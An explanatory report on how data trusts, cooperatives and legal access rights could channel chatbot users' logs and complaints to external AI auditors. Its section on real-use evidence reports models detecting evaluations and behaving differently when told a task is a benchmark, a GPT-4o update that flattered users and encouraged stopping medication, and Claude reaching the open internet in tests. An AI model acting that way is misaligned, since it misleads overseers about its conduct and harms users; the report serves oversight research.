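# Data Trusts and Data Cooperatives as a Source of User Evidence for AI Audits

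## What users hold and what an outside auditor needs

Data trusts and data cooperatives are intermediaries, organisations that hold people's data or negotiate over it on their behalf. In a data trust, trustees manage data, or legal rights over it, and owe the beneficiaries fiduciary duties, which are legally enforceable duties of loyalty and care. A data cooperative belongs to the people whose data it pools, and they govern it democratically. Chatbot users could give their records and complaints to an intermediary, which would pass them to an auditor as evidence about the AI system. No organisation appears to do all of this today, though researchers, unions and campaigns have done parts of it.

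User evidence comes in two forms, logs and complaints. A log is a record of a person's interactions with an AI system, such as a chat transcript with times and model names. A complaint is a person's report that the system did something harmful or wrong, with or without a supporting log. The provider is the company that operates the system and holds its full records.

An external audit is an assessment of the system by people who neither built it nor answer to its provider. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, distinguish these third-party audits from those done by a company's own staff or contractors. They also observe that outside auditors mostly get data on terms that suit the audited organisation, regardless of what the research requires. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, divide the oversight of AI into auditing models before deployment, monitoring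 them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Users' records exist only once a system is in use, so they are relevant to investigating incidents and to auditing products already on the market.

### Who holds what

Chatbot users can usually retrieve much of their chat history. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues gathered ChatGPT histories from 300 people who had used their right to a copy of their personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The files contained prompts and replies, with an identifier, a creation time and a model name for each message. They could also include the user's ratings of replies and any files the user uploaded or ChatGPT generated.

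The provider has all of this and much more. Its records include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. They often also include hidden reasoning, the working text that the model produces before it replies. Providers run trials of different product variants and keep the experiment assignments, which record which variant each user got. They also keep the safety flags that automatic filters attach to suspect exchanges.

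| Record | User | Provider | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and files | Yes | Yes | What passed between user and system, and when |
| What happened after the chat | Yes | Rarely | Whether anyone acted on a reply and came to harm |
| System prompt | No | Yes | Whether the provider's instructions led to the reply |
| Hidden reasoning | In part or not at all | Yes, if kept | How the model arrived at the reply |
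| Exact model version | A model name at most | Yes | Whether two complaints concern the same system |
| Experiment assignments | No | Yes | Whether a trial feature caused the fault |
| Safety flags | Seldom | Yes | Whether the provider's filters caught the exchange |
| Everyone else's logs | No | Yes | How common the fault is |

An auditor needs to know the exact model version because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. If a log records only the name GPT-4o, an auditor has to work out from the date which version the user met. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call the missing item model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and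 settings that produced it. Without one, an auditor who tests the current system has to assume that the same system caused the harm.

AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools, produce a longer record, but users receive a smaller share of it. Users generally see the agent's closing message and any steps the interface displays. They can also check their own accounts for what the agent did, such as an email it sent or a file it altered. Exports may include some of the intermediate steps. In the ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, each message is labeled as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool.

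The full trace of tool calls stays with the agent's operator, along with the agent's stored memory and the results of any permission checks. Even the operator may lack parts of the trace. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the complete text a model receives at a given step is usually lost after the request unless someone logs it. When a bank or clinic builds its assistant on another company's model, the bank or clinic has the traces and the system prompt, while the developer has the model and its training data.

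### Three kinds of audit access

Auditors classify their access by how much of the system they can inspect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate these levels of access with an invented incident in which a financial advice firm deploys an AI assistant that runs on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised.

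An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This is enough to answer a question such as "Does the assistant recommend this product when a client asks for a safe investment?" In the invented case, a regulator with this access can establish a pattern of harmful behaviour but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the material that reached it. The regulator later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

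Grey-box access, or access to partial internal records, adds logs, system prompts, tool-call traces and the documents the assistant retrieved. With these, the auditor can investigate whether a planted document or a failed check triggered the reply. The firm in the example has such records and finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the checks ran as configured.

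Full internal access, or white-box access, covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and its configuration. Determining whether training put this behaviour into the model requires this level of access. In the example, the provider traces the steering to doctored data in the model's final round of training, which neither the firm nor the regulator could have done alone.

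Authors use these labels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. It treats the system prompt separately, as information, and places it among the least that a company might disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, with source code and documentation. Logs and settings matter far more than word probabilities for evidence from users, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun's usage is more convenient.

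Members' logs consist of inputs and outputs, so they are black-box evidence. Their advantage over an auditor's own queries is that they are dated records of what the system did in real exchanges, including exchanges with versions that no longer exist. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest to reach for the people first affected. An intermediary can therefore expect to have fairly strong evidence of what happened but weak evidence of why. It can still help narrow the search for a cause by giving the auditor message identifiers and times, so that the auditor can ask the provider for particular records instead of everything.

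Providers currently decide largely for themselves how much access to grant auditors. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on an internal report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the reviewers, who belong to the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Outside evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two of them had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

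### Why evidence from real use matters

Testers look for the failures they can think of, so they can miss others. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed OpenAI's checks, but users complained online that the model flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, take the episode as proof that ordinary users notice faults that a developer has missed. They add that it was an easy case because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts, whereas a fault that affects a small group in a dull way may never spread on social media.

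Test prompts also lack the context of a user's earlier chats. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an AI judge rate the safety of 15,555 real health conversations twice, once with each reply on its own and once with what the user had revealed in earlier chats. About one in four of the conversations that looked safe in isolation were rated unsafe when the judge had that context. Advice on fasting, for instance, carries little risk for a healthy adult but serious risk for someone with an eating disorder, who may have mentioned it weeks before. Since the judge was a language model, not a clinician, the figure measures apparent risk rather than injury. Still, an auditor who writes prompts from scratch would have trouble inventing histories like these.

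A newer reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

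A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently, and there is less evidence on whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The experiment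 took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but an effect of that size would make a clean test result hard to interpret.

Logs of real use avoid part of the difficulty because nobody staged the exchange, but a model may still suspect a test during an ordinary conversation. The user's copy will often lack the model's reasoning, where that suspicion would appear.

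Providers can study real use without an intermediary and with far more data, but their searches can still miss things. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff came across while assembling material for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million internal transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These transcripts came from tests and training, not customers' chats, but the case suggests that an outsider can help even when the provider holds every record. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more generally that no single party has a complete view,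 because internal teams have the deepest technical access while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests do not bring out.

### An intermediary with 20,000 members

Suppose an intermediary has 20,000 members who all use the same general-purpose chatbot. One week, 40 of them complain that it encouraged them to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Some attach the conversation, and others describe it from memory.

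The intermediary's archive could be large. People in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample had about 162 conversations each. At that rate, the 20,000 members would have about 3.2 million conversations, roughly 250,000 of them about health. That assumes every member hands over a full history, which is unlikely. The members would also be a tiny fraction of the chatbot's users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a figure of 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT in 2025. If the chatbot had that many, one user in 35,000 would be a member, and people who joined might differ from those who did not.

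For the 40 complaints to become audit evidence, several people have to act in turn:

1. A person joins the intermediary and agrees to rules on what it may do with their data.
2. The member gets a log from the provider, through an export button or through an access request, which is a demand under data protection law for a copy of one's personal data.
3. The member hands over the log, a complaint or both, and describes what happened after the chat.
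4. The intermediary's staff check the material, remove details that could identify members or other people, and group the complaints that seem to concern the same fault.
5. Analysts compare the complaints with what they can find out about the reference population, meaning everyone who used the system.
6. An external auditor examines the evidence under agreed conditions and tries to reproduce the fault on the live system.
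7. The auditor asks the provider for the records that members lack. If the provider refuses, the intermediary can bargain on its members' behalf or turn to a regulator or court with the power to order access.

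## Trusts, cooperatives and the duties they owe their members

An intermediary needs a legal form before it can accept anyone's logs, and that form determines what members can do if the intermediary misuses their logs. The main options are the trust and the cooperative. An ordinary contract is easier to set up than either but usually protects members less.

### How a trust works

In a trust, a settlor transfers an asset, the trust property, to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but has to use it for the benefit of a beneficiary. The terms usually appear in a trust deed. Houser and Bagby (2023), in *The Data Trust Solution to Data Sharing Problems*, give the example of English crusaders who transferred their land to others before they left. The trustees often failed to return it, and courts of equity held them to their promises.

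Courts supervise trustees, and a beneficiary can sue one who breaks the terms of the trust. Trustees must act only for the beneficiaries (the duty of loyalty) and manage the property prudently (the duty of care). They must also be impartial between beneficiaries whose interests differ. They can charge for their work but cannot make secret profits from their position. Houser and Bagby write that a trust deed can relax these duties, so a member would have to read the deed to know how much protection it offers.

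An organisation called a "data trust" does not necessarily owe these duties. A 2017 report for the British government made the term popular, but described a data trust as "not a legal entity or institution" (Lau, Penner and Wong, 2019, *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*). Many later projects have used the name for data-sharing agreements between organisations, which may have no trustee in the legal sense.

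### Trustees who exercise members' rights

*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes trusts in the full legal sense, whose members would normally be both settlors and beneficiaries. Members would pool their rights under data protection law, such as the rights to get a copy of their data, move it elsewhere and have it erased. Trustees would exercise these rights for all the members and negotiate with the companies that hold the data. The law may not let people delegate their rights in this way, a problem that Delacroix and Lawrence think legislation would have to resolve.

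Delacroix and Lawrence argue for a trust because its duties are strict. Under the ordinary law of negligence, an organisation only has to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and the person suing has to prove that it did not. They argue that this is too weak for people who can neither see nor understand most of what happens to their data. A trustee owes the beneficiaries undivided loyalty and, in a dispute, has to show that their interests came first.

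Delacroix and Lawrence also want many trusts with different terms, so that people can choose one that suits them and switch later. One trust might make data freely available for public benefit, another might minimize risk, and a third might seek the highest financial return. In audits, one trust could release logs to any approved auditor, while another could ask each member every time. Delacroix and Lawrence set four conditions for such a system to work: new trusts must be easy to create, members' data must be secure, the data must be portable between computer systems, and trustees must be able to have it erased from a company's systems if they disapprove of how the company uses it.

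A trust of this kind does not have to store any data. One trust could set the policy and pay another to run the servers, or members could keep their own files and give the trustees authority over them. An intermediary for audits might prefer to start with the second arrangement, since an archive of private chats is expensive to secure and attractive to thieves.

Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that few people may be interested enough to join a data trust, and that those who do may already know more than most about data, so trusts could strengthen the people who need them least. They consider enrolling everyone in a publicly funded default trust, as some countries do with pensions, but warn that this is paternalistic and that people would need an easy way to leave. They also acknowledge that strict duties are worth little if a trustee cannot afford to compensate the people it harms. They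 raise the possibility of compulsory insurance but do not settle who should pay for it.

### Cooperatives

Each member of a cooperative traditionally has one vote, however much they have contributed, and the members elect the directors. A member who hands over five years of chats would therefore have no more say than one who sends a single complaint.

In *Data Cooperatives*, Hardjono and Pentland (2019) compare data cooperatives to trade unions and to credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers. They suggest that credit unions, which have almost 100 million American members, could store members' data as well as their money. Each member would have a personal data store, held by the cooperative or elsewhere, and could add data, remove it or suspend access. Members would agree on bylaws on who may use the data and for what purpose.

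The cooperative itself would analyse the pooled data, mainly for its members' benefit. Hardjono and Pentland give the example of ride-hailing drivers, who could compare their incomes across similar routes and find out whether the company pays them fairly. Chatbot users could likewise find out whether other members had received the same dangerous advice.

Members' data would never leave the cooperative's store. The cooperative would vet an outsider's program, run it on the data and return only the answer. By default, the answer would cover a group large enough to hide individuals, and an answer about one person would require that person's informed consent. An auditor could use this method to count how many members discussed stopping a medicine, but it would be much less useful to an auditor who needs to read the conversations and repeat them on the live system. An intermediary for audits would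 therefore need a second procedure for releasing transcripts.

Hardjono and Pentland say that a data cooperative has a fiduciary obligation first and foremost to its members, while Houser and Bagby describe data cooperatives as informal bodies without the fiduciary duties of a trustee. The duties depend largely on the statute and bylaws that govern a particular cooperative. In many legal systems, directors owe their duties to the organisation, which is a separate legal person, and owe individual members much less. Members who want directors to answer to them personally should have this written into the bylaws.

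The two forms can be combined. Delacroix and Lawrence note that a trust deed could oblige trustees to consult members continuously, which would make the trust work much like a cooperative while leaving the trustees' duties intact. It also seems workable for a cooperative to appoint a separate trustee to hold the most sensitive logs.

### Who can sue, instruct and leave

An intermediary could also contract with its members and owe them whatever the terms promise. Or it could be their agent, with authority to act on their behalf. An agent normally owes fiduciary duties to the person it represents and has to follow that person's instructions. The table gives the usual position in England and similar legal systems, though deeds, bylaws and local statutes can change it.

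| Form | Who can sue | Who can instruct | How a member leaves | If the intermediary fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private trust | Any beneficiary | Nobody, unless the deed allows it | As the deed provides | The trustee's own creditors cannot take trust property |
| Charitable trust | The Attorney General or a charity regulator | Nobody; trustees pursue the charitable purpose | By ceasing to contribute, with no claim on trust property | The property stays tied to the purpose |
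| Cooperative | The cooperative, and members in limited cases | Members, by vote | By resigning under the bylaws | Creditors can claim what the cooperative owns |
| Contract | The member, for breach | Whoever the contract names | By ending the contract | The member usually queues with other creditors |
| Agency | The member | The member | By withdrawing authority | The member can appoint someone else |

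A private trust can give members more say than the table suggests. Lau and colleagues describe a nomineeship, in which the trustee also agrees by contract to carry out the beneficiaries' orders. Companies use it for joint ventures, sometimes with a committee that instructs the trustee on the owners' behalf. A trust with 20,000 members would need such a committee, because the trustee could hardly take orders from each of them.

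When a member leaves, their data is harder to separate than money would be, because a conversation may concern two members, only one of whom wants to go. Delacroix and Lawrence would let each trust set its own rules for separating such data. Leaving also doesn't delete copies an auditor already holds, so the intermediary would need a contract requiring the auditor to delete them. In Europe, members keep the legal right to request erasure under any of these forms, although the GDPR makes exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair.

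Insolvency raises a similar problem. A trust can keep members' rights away from creditors, but anyone with access to the servers that hold the files can copy them. A beneficiary may have a remedy afterwards. Porcaro (2021) argues in *In trust, data* that trust law could let beneficiaries claw back products derived from their data without permission.

English courts have offered some help even where there is no trust. Lau and colleagues discuss *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), in which a company that managed a customer's database refused access until the customer paid its bill. A garage can keep a car until its bill is paid, but the Court of Appeal held that this right does not extend to digital files, because they are not physical property. An unpaid hosting company would therefore have trouble withholding an intermediary's archive. In *Fairstar v Adkins* (2013), a company obtained business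 emails from its former managing director's personal account because the director had been its agent. Members who had appointed an intermediary as their agent could try the same argument to recover their records.

### Can anyone hold data in trust?

The main legal objection to data trusts is that a trust needs property and data may not be property. A 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded for this reason that data could not form the basis of a trust in any country that has trust law.

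Lau and colleagues accept the premise that information is not property. In *Boardman v Phipps*, an English case of 1967, Lord Upjohn said that information "is not property at all". Digital copying illustrates why. When Alice emails a file to Bob, his computer builds a second file from instructions, and Alice still has the first. So Alice can give up her own copy of a chat, but she cannot transfer the information to Bob as she could a book.

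But they reject the conclusion, because a trustee holds a right. A solicitor who keeps a client's money in a bank account has a claim against the bank, not particular coins or notes, and people put such claims in trust every day. Lau and colleagues say the rule covers any right with economic value. It can even cover a right that its owner cannot transfer. In *Don King Productions v Warren*, a dispute between two boxing promoters, the Court of Appeal accepted a trust over non-transferable contracts for personal services. Lau and colleagues consider the judgment poorly reasoned, since the court could have reached the same result by treating only the money from the contracts as trust property. A later case on an untransferable debt supports the same rule.

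They also discuss a case much like that of a chatbot account. Samantha stores family files with a cloud company and declares that she holds her access to them in trust for her children. Her contract almost certainly forbids her to give the children access, and sharing her password with them would probably breach the contract. The trust would still be valid, but awkward to run. A member who tried to place a live ChatGPT account in trust would face the same obstacles. It would be simpler to download the chats, send a copy to the trustee and sign a binding promise that gives the trustee access on agreed terms.

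Delacroix and Lawrence go further and want trustees to hold the rights that data protection law creates. They see no public policy reason against this, and they contrast these rights with a licence to practise dentistry, which a Canadian court found too closely bound to its holder. That contrast is weaker than the argument about contracts. Lau and colleagues explain that some rights, such as the right to vote, are too personal to go into a trust, and Delacroix and Lawrence trace data protection rights to human rights. They cite no case in which a court accepted such a trust. Classifying data protection rights as suitable for a trust might also have odd effects in bankruptcy, because courts use a similar test to decide which of a bankrupt person's rights pass to creditors. If access to one's chat history counts as an economic asset, creditors might ask for it.

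The weaker claim may be enough for audits. An intermediary that relies on copies its members upload needs only the access rights that members grant it by agreement, and English law seems able to support a trust over those rights. The doubt matters more for an intermediary that wants to demand records from providers in its members' names.

United States law is less favourable to data trusts. In *Data Types, Data Doubts & Data Trusts*, Marinotti argues that American trust law does not allow general data trusts. The word "data" covers personal information, individual files, trade secrets and content made by AI, and Marinotti thinks each needs different rules. It is premature to treat data trusts as a general solution until courts or legislators settle which of these can be trust property, and legislators who have to act sooner should compare data trusts with the other schemes they could create.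 A 2021 workshop of the Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme, reached the related conclusion that data trusts depend on people having rights over their data that a trustee can hold, and that those rights differ from country to country.

Marinotti's objection and the English reply are partly compatible, because Lau and colleagues defend trusts over particular rights to particular files, while Marinotti objects to a single legal device for every kind of data. An archive of chat logs is narrower than that. However, the United States has no general federal privacy law, so many Americans have fewer statutory rights to put in a trust.

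Houser and Bagby, writing about the United States, propose treating a data trust as a set of contracts with members, data users and service providers, which avoids having to decide whether data is property. But this brings back the weakness that led people to trusts in the first place, because contract law, as Houser and Bagby acknowledge, imposes only a limited duty of good faith. An intermediary built this way would have to write loyalty, care and impartiality into its terms. It would also have to give members a right to enforce the auditor's promises, because a person who is not party to a contract often cannot sue under it.

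Under one proposed design, a data trust would consider the needs of everyone involved, including the organisations that use the data. Its proponents concede that traditional trust law would regard this as a conflict of interest. An audit trust could avoid the conflict by treating auditors as outsiders whose requests it may refuse.

### Making the provider the fiduciary

If users need loyalty, the law could demand it directly from the provider. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, has argued that online companies should be "information fiduciaries". *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes the definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that, because of its relationship with someone, has "taken on special duties" regarding information it obtains in that relationship. The model is doctors and lawyers, who learn intimate things about people who depend on them and whom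 the law forbids to use that knowledge against those people. Chatbot users also confide in a service whose workings they cannot inspect, so the comparison fits them at least as well as it fits users of social media.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree that large platforms do harm that calls for a legal response, but doubt that Balkin's proposal is the right one. In an introduction to a *Symposium* on the article, they argue that the directors of a company such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Because advertisers pay the company, it has little financial reason to put users first. Balkin would leave the advertising business in place, so Khan and Pozen do not see how users' interests could prevail when the two duties conflict. They also fear that the proposal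 would distract from the companies' market power, which they consider the main source of harm.

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020), a reply on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, objects that this argument, if accepted, would also undermine regulation that is common in other industries, especially financial services. An investment firm, for instance, has shareholders and still owes duties to its clients. This is a fair answer to the claim that the duties are legally incompatible, but a weaker one to the point about incentives, because a company that owes a duty can still have a strong incentive to interpret it narrowly.

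Delacroix and Lawrence agree with Khan and Pozen about divided loyalty. They compare Balkin's information fiduciary to a doctor who earns a commission on prescriptions, and conclude that a company cannot owe undivided loyalty to users while it profits from their data. Audits sharpen this conflict. A provider funded by subscriptions may have less reason to exploit its users' data than an advertising platform has, but in an audit it is asked to hand over evidence of its own faults. Few companies are likely to judge impartially whether disclosure is in their users' interests.

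An independent intermediary has no shareholders in the provider's business, so it avoids that conflict, but it can have others. It needs funding, and a grant from a provider or a fee from an auditor could influence what it releases. Its staff may want a prominent investigation that does little for members. Members can also disagree with one another, and loyalty to all of them does not determine whom to favour.

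Khan and Pozen's other criticisms apply to intermediaries too. They stress that a fiduciary relationship normally assumes a beneficiary who understands its core terms, whereas surveys found that over two-thirds of Facebook users did not know the company classified their interests and traits. People may join a data trust with no better understanding of its deed. A trust can give members somebody to act for them, but it does not change the provider's market power or its control of the records that members lack.

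### India's consent managers

India has tried a third approach, in which a statute creates the intermediary and requires it to be loyal to its users. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, a consent manager is a registered organisation that runs a platform where people give, manage and withdraw consent across many services (Clyde & Co, *Decrypting India’s Data Protection Regime*, 2025). According to SGCMS's *Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDPA) Rules, 2025*, consent managers must act in a fiduciary capacity towards the people they serve. They must also avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations that use the data, which Indian law confusingly calls "data fiduciaries".

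This settles by legislation what Lau and Marinotti dispute. The rules impose the duty, so it does not depend on identifying trust property. A consent manager does not need to be a trust or a cooperative, but it must be a company. Lidings' *India's DPDPA implementing regulations come into force* lists the entry requirements, which include incorporation in India and a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. The net worth requirement offers some assurance that a consent manager can compensate people for its mistakes, but it would exclude many small volunteer groups.

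The scheme is too new to show whether a statutory duty of loyalty works. Lidings gives 14 November 2026 as the date the rule on consent managers takes effect, and Mondaq's *Regulatory update notification of the digital personal data protection rules 2025* gives 13 November, so any consent manager registered under it has had only weeks to operate.

Its job is also narrower than an audit intermediary's. It passes on each person's choices and keeps records of consents, notices and data sharing for at least seven years. An Indian chatbot user might one day use such a platform to approve a transfer of chats to an auditor. Another body would still have to collect complaints, look for patterns in them and decide which auditor deserves access. The consent records could help that body by showing an auditor exactly what each person had agreed to and when.

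### Deciding whether to release logs

Suppose the intermediary with 20,000 members is a private trust. An auditor asks it for the conversations behind its 40 complaints about medication and, for comparison, health conversations from all its other members.

Loyalty requires the trustees to ask what the members would gain. The Open Data Institute's legal report pointed out that ordinary trustees cannot allow a socially useful purpose unless it also benefits the beneficiaries, and most of the people who would gain from a safer chatbot are not members. The trustees could reply that members use the same chatbot and would be safer too. Their position would be stronger if the deed named supporting external audits as a purpose from the start, so that everyone who joined had accepted it. Loyalty also forbids the trustees to release the logs because the auditor pays well, or to withhold them because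 the provider is a donor.

A charitable trust would not have to show that it benefits its members. Lau and colleagues explain that research can be a charitable purpose in English law if the subject is useful, the public benefits and the results will reach other people. Such a trust would find it hard to accept a provider's veto over publication, like the one Anthropic held over METR's review. But its members would lose the right to sue, since only the Attorney General or a charity regulator could hold the trustees to their purpose.

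The duty of care concerns how the trustees carry out the release. They would check the auditor's security and independence, remove names and send no more than the audit requires. They should write down their reasons, because they would have to justify the decision in a later dispute. Care can also count against refusal. If 40 people report the same dangerous advice and the trustees do nothing for months, more members may come to harm.

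Impartiality is harder to satisfy, because the members stand to gain and lose different things. The 40 want an investigation. The others would mostly serve as a comparison group, and some of their chats may reveal an illness or an abortion. One complainant might be suing the provider and want to withhold a conversation until the trial. The trustees must consider each group's interests and cannot sacrifice the quieter members to the more vocal ones, though they need not treat everyone identically.

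The trustees could reasonably release full transcripts only from complainants who agree, and answer the auditor's questions about everyone else with counts, using the method Hardjono and Pentland describe. The auditor would learn less about the comparison group than it had hoped. If the auditor could show that counts were inadequate, the trustees could ask a sample of the other members for permission to release their transcripts.

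In a cooperative, the members could vote on the request or on a general policy for such requests. The 40 complainants would have 0.2% of the votes, so a majority worried about privacy could block the release of conversations the 40 wanted to share. If most members were keen on the audit, they could also vote to release other people's medical histories. The bylaws should therefore let each member decide whether to share their own transcripts, and have members vote on which auditors the cooperative will work with.

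## Using members' legal rights to obtain their logs

The quickest way to get a chat history is usually an export button. An intermediary needs to use its members' legal rights when a provider has no such button, or when an auditor wants records that the export leaves out, such as safety flags on a member's account. In Europe these rights come from the GDPR, which covers any provider that offers its service to people in the EU. The GDPR gives these rights to individuals, so an intermediary has to find out which rights it can exercise for its members.

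### Access, portability and representation

Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, lets anyone ask an organisation whether it processes their personal data and, if it does, get a copy. The organisation must also explain why it uses the data, who has received it and how long it expects to keep it. The right extends to data that the organisation produced about the person, which can include a safety flag or a guess at the user's age.

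Article 20, the right to data portability, covers less data but guarantees a better format. It applies only to data the person provided, and only where the organisation processes it by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. The organisation must supply the data in a structured, machine-readable form and, where technically feasible, send it directly to another organisation. European regulators count records of a person's activity, such as a search history, as data the person provided, but not the inferences a company draws about them.

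A member's prompts and uploaded files clearly fall under Article 20. The chatbot's replies may not, because the provider's model wrote them. Prompts without replies would be almost useless to an auditor. An intermediary should therefore base its requests on Article 15 and cite Article 20 mainly for the format and the direct transfer.

If a provider refuses a member's request for logs, Article 80 lets the member authorise a non-profit body to complain to a data protection authority or go to court for them. The body must have public-interest objectives in its statutes and be active in data protection. A charitable trust could probably meet these conditions more easily than a cooperative that pays its surplus to members. The body can claim compensation for a member only if national law allows it.

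The GDPR has no rule on appointing someone to make an access or portability request. National agency law governs the appointment instead, and European regulators accept requests from a representative who can prove their authority. An intermediary can therefore act as its members' agent without settling whether a trustee can hold data protection rights, a question Delacroix and Lawrence leave to legislators. The preamble to the Data Governance Act, a 2022 EU law on data intermediaries, describes data protection rights as personal rights that people cannot waive, so a member who has signed a mandate can still make their own request or withdraw the mandate.

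| Right | What it can produce | Can an intermediary use it for a member? |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the member's personal data and an explanation of its use | Yes, as an agent under national law |
| Portability (Article 20) | Data the member provided, in machine-readable form | Yes, as an agent; the provider may send the file directly |
| Representation (Article 80) | A complaint or lawsuit after a refusal | Only if it is a qualifying non-profit |
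| Right to know (California) | The specific personal information a business has collected | Yes, as an authorised agent, with limits on how it uses the data |

### How a pooled request works

A pooled request is a batch of individual requests that an intermediary prepares together. Each request is still legally separate, so a mistake in one does not invalidate the others. For example, an intermediary with 20,000 members might use a pooled request to seek the provider's records on the 40 who complained about medication advice.

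Each of the 40 members first signs a mandate that names the provider, the account and the records they want. The mandate should state separately whether the intermediary may receive the files and whether it may complain or sue on the member's behalf. A general membership form from three years ago would give the provider a reason to doubt that the member had agreed to this request.

The provider has to know who is making each request and can demand more information if it has reasonable doubts, since sending someone's health conversations to an impostor would be a serious breach. The simplest method is for each member to send the request from their logged-in account, using text drafted by the intermediary. If the intermediary sends all 40 requests itself, the provider has to check 40 identities and 40 mandates. The intermediary does not need members' passwords for either method and should not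 ask for them.

A good request is specific. For example, a member might ask for all conversations from two particular months, with times, message identifiers and model versions, as well as any safety flags on those conversations, any product trial that included the account, and any notes from staff who reviewed the chats. A member may also ask for everything, but a provider that holds a lot of data about them can ask them to specify what they want. The right covers only records that exist, so a provider that never stored the exact model version does not have to reconstruct it.

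The provider has one month to respond. It can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month. Members who write on 1 March may therefore receive nothing until 1 June, and by then the provider may have replaced the model or deleted some records under its normal schedule. Members should export their transcripts on the day they complain and use the formal request for everything else.

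Pooling is most useful when the replies arrive, because the intermediary can compare them. If 31 files contain a model version and nine do not, the intermediary knows that the provider keeps this field and can ask for it in the other nine. A member with a single file could not have known that anything was missing.

A provider that refuses a request must give its reasons within a month and tell the member how to challenge the refusal. The member can complain to a data protection authority, which is free but can be slow. Several large technology companies have their main European office in Ireland, so the Irish authority often leads on complaints about them. The member can also go to court. The intermediary might do best to fund one or two strong cases, since a judgment in those would probably determine how the provider responds to other members' requests.

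### Authorised agents in California

California's privacy law gives residents a similar right to know what personal information a business has collected about them. Unlike the GDPR, it expressly lets them make the request through an authorised agent. The business can ask the agent for the resident's signed permission. It can also ask the resident to verify their identity or confirm the permission directly, unless the agent holds a power of attorney. The business has 45 days to respond, which it can extend to 90, and does not have to answer the same person more than twice in 12 months.

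The state's regulations allow an authorised agent to use a resident's information only to fulfil the request, verify identity or prevent fraud. An intermediary that received a file as an agent and then searched it for dangerous advice could be breaking this rule. It would be safer for the business to send the file to the member, who could then give the intermediary a copy under a separate agreement.

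Residents also have weaker remedies than Europeans, because they cannot sue a business for ignoring a request to know and have to rely on the state's attorney general or privacy agency to act.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The closest precedent for a pooled request comes from ride-hailing. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit that helps app-based workers obtain their data, supported drivers who took Uber and its Indian competitor Ola to court in Amsterdam, where both companies had European subsidiaries. The non-profit wanted to pool drivers' data to help them bargain collectively with the platforms.

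*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes six Uber drivers who asked for their personal data and for information on how Uber's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. They wanted to know how these systems made or influenced decisions about them. Other drivers brought a similar case against Ola.

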